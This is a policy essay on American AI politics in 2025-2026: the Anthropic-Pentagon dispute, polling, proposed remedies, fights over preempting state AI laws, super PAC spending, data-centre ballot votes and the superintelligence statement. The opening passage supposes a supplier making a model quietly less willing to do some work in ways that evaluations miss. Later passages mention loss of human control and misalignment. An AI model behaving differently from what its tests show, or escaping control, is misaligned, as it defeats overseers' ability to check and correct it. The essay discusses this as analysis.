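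Anthropic had little control over the models the Pentagon was already running. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter the model or switch it off. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the appeals majority pointed out that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. A supplier could make the next version less willing to do certain work, and the Pentagon's tests might not detect the change.

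Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at a hearing in May also suggested that AI's unpredictability gave the Pentagon good reason to see a risk. This is close to a worry about misalignment, used here to justify more power for the state. But it applies equally to suppliers that accept the Pentagon's terms, so it can't explain why only Anthropic got the label.

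Michael had more specific complaints. He said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. A commander who may need an answer within minutes has reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse an exception or object to an operation.

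The government's power over Anthropic was easier to see. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal could neither block an operation for long nor do much to protect Americans from surveillance.

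### Who took which side

The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic theologians, and former heads of the armed services. Some of these supporters may have cared more about free speech or contract law than about surveillance, but they came from well beyond the left.

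The only outside brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer wanted officials who answer to voters, not "profit-seeking corporations", to set the terms of war, an argument a progressive could make about almost any other industry.

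Populists on the right were less united. Hegseth attacked "Big Tech", but The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* treated the government as the danger. The progressive group Demand Progress worried about business and the state together. In its *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), the group's adviser Colin McGlynn condemned an "unholy alliance of AI and data brokers" that would fuel war and mass surveillance.

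### One worry or several

Two polls show how voters divided. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Trump's order, for its *Flash Survey* (2026). Change Research interviewed 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*.

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about other nations using military AI against the US | Morning Consult | 55% | 55% | 0 |
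| Very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans | Morning Consult | 59% | 48% | +11 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% | +15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| I side with Anthropic, not Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | +64 |

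The parties did not differ in how much they feared foreign power, and differed only moderately over their own government's power. They differed most when the question named Hegseth.

In February, 44% of Republicans who had heard of the dispute called a penalty necessary and 39% called it overreach. In March, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. Republicans may have been following Trump's lead after he attacked the company. But the March question presented Hegseth's argument under his name, and the February question went only to people who had heard of the dispute, so it is unclear how much opinion changed.

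Republicans also remained suspicious of the state. Demand Progress commissioned a progressive pollster to survey 1,251 likely voters on 6–8 March, and 52% of the Republicans thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. So within about a week, most Republicans sided with Hegseth in one poll and opposed something close to what Anthropic feared in another. They may trust Hegseth but not his successors, or may not have connected the two questions.

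Attitudes to the military probably explain some of the split. EMI Research Solutions (2026) found that Republicans favoured AI companies working with the government on defence by 47% to 19%, while Democrats opposed it by 39% to 25%. By contrast, Anthropic's reputation differed by only a point between the parties that May.

These results suggest that fear of foreign power and fear of one's own government are separate worries, at least politically. Fear of corporate power is harder to compare with them, because neither pollster asked how much people feared it. The published figures also don't show whether people who feared the government feared foreign armies or companies too. Many people seem to trust neither side of the dispute. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies and 22% chose an independent review board.

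Experts rank concentrated power high, but their answers don't separate its forms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. When asked to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralisation, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picking. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

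On average, the experts who assessed power centralisation gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions, and 11% if they took practical ones. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy. But the definition of power centralisation covered any "entities or groups" that gain power and resources, and the resulting inequality, so experts who feared Anthropic, the Pentagon or the Chinese government could all have chosen it.

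The experts also thought that the companies developing general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, including governments, had the most responsibility for addressing nearly every risk. The Anthropic case concerned the power of both kinds of institution.

### Giving the public half

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, wants to take some of that power from the companies, and his stated target is a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of data centres while the government arranges reviews of AI products. According to USA Today, the bill would also give the public 50% ownership of the largest American AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

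Public ownership could also compensate people for lost work. If the companies made $20 billion a year in profit and paid it all out, the public's half would be about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. At $2 trillion, it would be about $2,900. So the payments would be trivial until AI companies had captured a large part of the economy, which is probably when displaced workers would need them most.

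But someone has to vote the public's shares, and a government with half the votes could block any decision that needs a majority and would need few allies to pass one. A government that owned half of Anthropic could have tried to replace Amodei instead of threatening the company from outside, as Hegseth did. Sanders could answer that Congress should give the votes to independent trustees or make the shares non-voting. Non-voting shares would still pay dividends but would leave the executives in charge, which is the problem Sanders set out to solve.

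### When a remedy for one worry worsens another

Public ownership is one of several proposals that could reduce one danger and increase another. Licensing would require developers to get government approval before releasing, or even training, a powerful model. A pause would temporarily halt the development of more powerful models. Open weights are a model's published numerical settings, which let anyone with enough computing power run and alter it. A single national project would merge the leading companies' work into one government programme. The table gives likely effects, not measured ones.

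| Remedy | Misalignment | Labour displacement | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Helps if inspectors can recognise a dangerous model | Little effect | Restrains companies but strengthens the state |
| Pause | Helps if developers use the time for safety | Delays some losses | Stops leaders pulling ahead, but may help foreign rivals |
| Open model weights | Worsens, since nobody can recall a dangerous model | Makes automation cheaper, but spreads the gains | Weakens companies' control but helps foreign armies |
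| Public ownership | Unclear | Shares the profits but saves few jobs | Weakens private owners but strengthens the state |
| Single national project | Ends the race between American companies | Little effect | Strengthens the state most |

Licensing has support in both parties. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong backing among Democrats and Republicans for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. But an official who controlled licences could shut down a company's whole business, whereas Hegseth could only cut Anthropic off from defence work. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the power to an independent agency, writing the safety criteria into law and letting companies appeal. The protection would depend on judges, though, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's case differed over how far to trust the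 government. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford lawyers, unless it applied only to models so expensive that no small company could build them.

Critics of a pause say that it would leave today's leading companies in front and let China catch up. The first objection is weak if AI speeds up AI research, because the leaders would then pull further ahead without a pause. The objection about China is more serious, but supporters can answer it with an agreement between countries to pause together, provided that each could check the others' data centres. A pause would do less for workers, since employers could keep automating jobs with existing models.

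If Claude's weights had been open, the Pentagon could have trained away any reluctance to do certain work in its own copy, and no company could have cut off its access. That would satisfy Thayer, but it would also remove the restraint that Anthropic wanted, and foreign armies could retrain the model too. Defenders of open weights can reply that OpenAI's deal showed how little one company's refusal restrains a government, and that open models let independent researchers look for faults. They can also accept an exception for the most dangerous models, but that would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies, where the worry about corporate power is greatest.

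A national project appeals to people who think competition makes companies careless. Saeri and colleagues found that experts rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities. A single government programme could take its time, at least if no foreign programme was close behind. But no supplier could then refuse the government anything, and one mistake could affect every advanced American model. Supporters can point to nuclear weapons, which the American government has controlled for decades without becoming a dictatorship. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could read citizens' messages and replace officials who might refuse an order. Congress would need to oversee the project's uses as closely as its safety.

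Public ownership might also make misalignment more likely, by giving the government a financial reason to favour fast growth. A public fund could instead accept lower profits for the sake of safety, which private investors may be reluctant to do. The outcome would depend on the fund's legal duties. If voters came to rely on its dividends, politicians would find it hard to slow the companies down.

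So people who fear AI may want different laws even if their fears reinforce each other, as the headline experiments suggest they sometimes do. Among people who fear misalignment, those who also fear corporate power could accept licensing, while those who also fear the state might prefer a pause.

Some remedies avoid this conflict by limiting what anyone may do with AI. A law could require a warrant before the government uses AI to monitor an American. Morning Consult found that 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought such monitoring without a warrant violated the Constitution. Parnell had said that the military did not want mass surveillance, and elected politicians would set the rule, as Thayer wanted. But such a law would not address misalignment or job losses, and a government determined to break it would need only one company willing to supply the AI.

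## The fight over blocking state AI laws

Most American laws on AI come from the states, because Congress has passed very few. In 2025 and 2026 politicians in Washington tried several times to impose preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. People with very different worries about AI worked together to defeat the first attempt, but they disagreed when later bills offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

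### From a House bill to a 99–1 vote

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea in the Senate. The committee's version, released on 5 June, tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Only states that gave up regulating AI could receive a share. Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers wanted the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their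 competition with China.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and removing the ban from the bill took a simple majority. If all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove the ban, they needed only four Republicans to join them. One likely Republican opponent of the ban was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of a musician's voice.

Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025) describes how Cruz tried to win Blackburn over on the last weekend of June by offering to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws that protected children or performers. Critics replied that states still could not enforce AI rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so the exemptions might not have protected much. Blackburn agreed to the deal but abandoned it less than 24 hours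 later, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins as sponsors of an amendment to remove the whole ban.

The Senate passed that amendment 99 to 1, after four in the morning on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the entire budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

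The ban was closer to passing than the margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group Common Sense Media opposed the ban, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Once the ban was certain to lose, senators had little reason to go on record in its favour.

### An opponent in common

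The reasons in this table come from Brown and O'Brien's report, Axios (2025), a statement Blackburn gave to MeriTalk, and Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025).

| Who opposed the ban | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | "Big Tech" could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" | MeriTalk |
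| Other Republican senators | Their states had useful AI rules and might lose internet grants | Axios |
| Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and most other Republican governors | States have a right to regulate AI | Brown and O'Brien |
| Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide | Companies could release products that harm children | Brown and O'Brien |
| Consumer Federation of America | States were protecting consumers and workers | Consumer Federation of America |
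| AI safety advocates | Companies would avoid accountability for their products | Brown and O'Brien |

Distrust of technology companies comes up most often, but the people who shared it disagreed about what the companies were doing wrong. Blackburn thought they mistreated conservatives and musicians, while Garcia objected to a chatbot's conversations with a child. Job losses appear only as part of a general concern for workers. Nobody in the table mentions catastrophe, although it was why many safety advocates cared about state laws. Accountability was a better public argument for them, because a governor or a grieving parent could agree with it without believing that AI might escape human control.

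Some of these allies would have opposed each other's laws. Cruz blamed the defeat partly on left-wing groups that wanted states to "mandate woke AI", and plenty of Republicans who voted against the ban would dislike a Californian rule against biased software as much as he did. They didn't have to settle that argument, because without the ban Arkansas and California could write different laws.

The vote is also evidence about elite cues. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before, but most Republican governors had publicly opposed it, so a senator who wanted to follow the party could have followed either Trump or the governors. Trump's support was second-hand and a few hours old, so it was a much weaker cue than his rejection of a slowdown in September 2026.

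### Preemption by order and by trade

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants. The White House said it would leave alone laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers or children. These were among the laws that had united the 2025 opponents.

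A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the threat depended on lawsuits and money. Six months later, the administration had given no sign of using either, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require developers of the most advanced models to plan against catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and to hire independent auditors to check that they followed their plans. Democrats control the Illinois legislature and could have passed the bill without Republican votes.

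In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the federal government would have set rules for AI companies, including measures against catastrophic risks, whereas the 2025 ban had included nothing comparable.

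The offer divided groups that wanted AI regulated. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) and said that Big Tech was celebrating it. But industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, which studies the law on advanced AI, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but called it the best attempt so far. It would have welcomed a similar bill that blocked fewer state laws and gave federal officials more power.

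Their different worries help explain the split. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the draft would override a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large companies to mark images, audio and video made by AI. Someone who mainly fears misalignment could consider giving up these rules for federal checks on the most advanced models a good trade. A musician who wants to know whose recordings a company used, or a voter worried about faked videos, would lose protection and might get little in return.

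Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and submit to independent assessment, but would still override state safeguards. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, rates the bill above the draft but objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state" patchwork, in a statement published by Obernolte's office. Cruz's supporters had used the same argument to support blocking state laws without setting any federal standards.

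Some of the groups and legislators concerned with the most advanced models were the most willing to make a deal, while consumer groups generally refused to give up state laws. Many other Democrats preferred to wait for the November midterm elections, when they might win enough seats to write a stricter bill themselves.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Senate negotiators were working on that month. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

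### Trump's voters on jobs and China

Republican voters supported state regulation less than Republican governors did. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll* found that 59% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, and only 24% wanted to leave them to the states. Harris voters gave similar answers, 51% and 27%. Just 13% of Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out and let the market decide.

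This suggests that many Republicans could accept preemption if it came with federal rules. It also suggests that the states' rights objection comes more from state politicians than from their voters.

The poll also divided Trump's voters into those who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement and those who don't.

| Trump voters' answer | MAGA | Not MAGA |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
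| The administration has done enough to make sure the US leads on AI | 55% | 43% |
| Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | 42% | 54% |

On the last question, another 42% of MAGA voters favored developing AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. So no more than half of the president's most committed supporters had accepted the White House's argument about competition with China.

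The pattern fits the idea that people take cues from Trump, since the voters closest to him were less worried about jobs and more inclined to put speed first. But the two kinds of Trump voter may also differ in worldview, which the poll did not measure. The gap over jobs was a modest 9 points, and even among MAGA voters, fear of job losses was common enough to cause trouble for a Republican who promised only faster AI.

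### Two networks and one expensive primary

The industry meanwhile tried to elect a friendlier Congress through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major donor. By April it and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

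Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had Anthropic's backing. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Anthropic praising the nonprofit for opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That wording leaves room for a deal that freezes state laws in exchange for federal safeguards. A news report reposted by the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, described preemption as the networks' biggest disagreement but found them not completely opposed even on that. Both networks also wanted to protect children online.

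Together the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge's calculation from campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). About 42% of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Stan's total for the race is slightly higher than Sledge's.

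Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A critic of Leading the Future pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the group didn't celebrate the result. Democratic voters in the district had no prominent candidate who opposed regulating AI, so spending on the race could at most decide which supporter of regulation won.

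In Republican primaries, the industry's network could avoid mentioning AI. Before the Texas primary in March, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a means to "defeat China". The advertisement made no explicit reference to AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Its makers evidently thought Trump and China would appeal to voters more than a national rulebook for AI. Gober won the nomination, but one race is not enough to tell whether the advertisement helped.

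Republicans could also win by attacking the industry. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies disclose more about safety. He spoke out about it, campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" donors, and won his race for the state Senate in June. Fiefia complained that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" was telling Utah what to do. His complaint closely resembles Hegseth's about unelected technology executives, except that Fiefia was defending a state against the government in which Hegseth served.

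As data centres and job losses made AI less popular, the networks became more cautious. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Across the whole campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became the most prominent AI issue of the election. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and voted against data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other places banned them altogether (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures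 fared across 10 states*).

Local measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so a record of 40 out of 41 overstates how much of the country would vote the same way. But opposition was widespread. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

People again had different reasons for the same vote. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasised electricity costs and local control, concerns that conservatives could easily share. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasised pollution and the years Black environmental organisers had spent on the issue. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an activist in Texas said that rural voters resented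 politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

None of these complaints reflects a fear of misalignment, and a local ban does little about misalignment because a company can build somewhere else. The complaint about tax breaks comes closest to a fear of concentrated power, but it is about companies getting favours from the government, not what they might do with AI.

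Politicians divided over data centres much more than over other AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1, for AI sceptics, to 5, for AI boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican politicians therefore disagreed with many of their own voters. In the Annenberg survey that spring, more Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area than supported one. Trump had told communities in August that they would end up "backwards and poor" without data centres.

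Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, far more than the AI super PACs spent on all their candidates. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him, although Husted had sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades for data centres.

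In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That is plausible, but how much it helped can't be measured from the election results. Newsweek emphasized that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters, but it did not report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. If most of them were, the losers were just typical Republicans in a bad year for the party. Most of the Republicans whom Public First's side backed in close races also lost, which is hard to explain as a backlash against the industry's money.

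Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". If he is right, the new majority has a clearer mandate to lower electricity bills than to regulate dangerous models.

### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

The 99–1 Senate vote against preemption in 2025 is poor evidence that Congress was close to agreeing on AI regulation, because any bill is harder to pass than to stop. Opponents of preemption needed 51 senators to pass one amendment. To pass a federal AI law, they would normally need 60 senators to end debate, a majority of the House, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

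A law also has to name the harm it addresses and the official who will deal with it. A senator could vote to remove the ban because of musicians, children or Tennessee's right to govern itself, without having to say which mattered most. The FRONTIER Act addresses the risks of the most advanced models, which left some of the ban's 2025 opponents with little to gain from it.

But alliances to block a law are also vulnerable, because the other side can win over their members one at a time with concessions. Suppose five Republicans had opposed the ban in 2025, two to protect musicians and three to protect states' rights. With 47 Democrats, they would have had 52 votes for an amendment to remove it. An exemption for musicians would have cut that to 50, and a tied amendment fails, so Cruz could have saved the ban without offering the other three Republicans anything. These numbers are invented,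 but his offer to Blackburn followed the same logic and worked for most of a day.

A coalition is durable if it keeps members from several political camps after party leaders take sides or one member's demand is met. The opponents of the 2025 ban barely met that standard, and they had to hold together for only one night. The 2026 bills were a harder test because they offered something safety groups wanted, and some of those groups were willing to negotiate.

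Congress could try to keep every group's support by setting minimum federal standards and letting states go further. Safety groups would get rules for the most advanced models, Tennessee would keep the ELVIS Act, and California would keep its laws on training data and watermarks. But the companies that support federal rules do so mostly to avoid 50 different sets of state rules. Without preemption, they would have much less reason to accept the bill, and its sponsors would need to find the votes without their support.

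## The 2025 statement against building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, asked people to sign a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The groups that defeated preemption that year only had to stop a law, but the institute asked an even more varied group to call for one.

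The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists fears that people will become economically obsolete or lose their freedom, dignity and control, as well as threats to national security and possible extinction. The statement's demand mentions none of these fears, so people can sign it for any of them.

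The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures that evening. The count had reached 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is a modest total for a public petition, so the statement is notable mainly for who signed it.

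The signatories include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former White House adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

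### Why they signed

The first four quotations in this table come from the institute's launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bannon's comes from a September 2026 speech, which Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

| Signatory | In their own words | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
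| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | AI must be "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use" | Loss of control, and misuse |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Pursuing superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity" | Human dignity |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Creating it is "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary" | Religion and morality |
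| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Technology companies want to "make zillions of dollars serving ads" | Corporate power |
| Steve Bannon, right-wing strategist | Americans "are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" | Concentrated power |

None of the signatories quoted in the press release talked mainly about jobs, even though messages about jobs had scored best in the Seismic Foundation's test, which finished the day before the launch.

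People in every camp raised the loss of control. Moore objected to machines "that nobody knows how to control", and Walter Kim, the other evangelical leader, warned against building "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Neither mentioned God, so an atheist could accept both objections. The shared concern fits the AP-NORC poll in which both parties wanted AI kept under human control. However, the institute chose which quotations to publish and may have preferred those that suited its message.

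### One rule, several reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorised agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. A town might adopt a low speed limit because parents fear accidents and other residents hate noise, without either group having to persuade the other. Sunstein thought such agreements made society more stable and allowed people who disagree deeply to show each other respect.

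The main benefit for the institute was that people with different views could sign. Rice could do so without accepting Bannon's view of oligarchs. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz mentions that Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, would have worded the statement differently but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences. The agreement is also hard to undo by refuting one objection, since Moore would still think superintelligence immoral even if economists proved that it would create jobs.

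Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. The superintelligence statement is between the two, because it demands a specific rule but leaves "safely" and "strong" open to interpretation. Sunstein found that people who disagree about an abstraction can often agree on something more particular. The signatories, by contrast, agree on the general demand but are likely to disagree about the details.

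They could also disagree about when to lift the prohibition. If scientists reached a consensus that they could build superintelligence safely, Bengio, who spoke of advancing safely towards it, might be satisfied. Moore might not be, and would then have to rely on the second condition by persuading the public to withhold its consent. The first condition mostly addresses loss of control, so the second has to cover almost every other worry.

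### From a statement to a bill

In March 2026 the institute and its allies published a much longer document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes its 33 principles, which include no legal personhood for AI, labels that show whether someone is talking to a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Bannon, Beck and Rice endorsed it, as did the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

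Jobs were more prominent this time. Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wanted AI to work for the family and "the good of the American worker". The supporters included three labour organisations: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Unlike the 2025 statement, which offered everyone the same thing, the 33 principles could include something each group wanted.

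The organisations backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are less politically balanced than its famous endorsers. Among the 42 listed at the top, labour, consumer and progressive groups outnumber conservative ones. This imbalance matters because organisations have members and staff who can keep pressing legislators after a celebrity has lost interest.

Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, two days after Trump rejected a slowdown. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. The next day Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

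A week later Sanders introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The ban would be permanent, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). That makes the bill stricter than the statement, which has conditions for lifting the prohibition, so someone like Bengio could support one and not the other.

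Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but two progressives wrote it, and Cappelletti thought it had little chance in a Republican Congress. The coalition behind the bill was therefore much narrower than the one behind the statement.

Another campaign kept its broad appeal by avoiding politicians. In 2026 a group of popular video makers, who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them, asked people to sign Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". They include the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, whom few viewers are likely to associate with a political party. The campaign has not had to draft a law either.

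### Enforcement, the military and China

Sanders and Casar would give their agency power to monitor the most advanced models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. But Toscano accused the federal government of joining Silicon Valley in a project to "supplant the human person". Anyone who agrees with him has reason to oppose putting a federal department in charge of superintelligence. Bannon and Nader both endorsed criminal liability for executives, so left and right may find it easier to agree on punishing companies than on who should supervise them.

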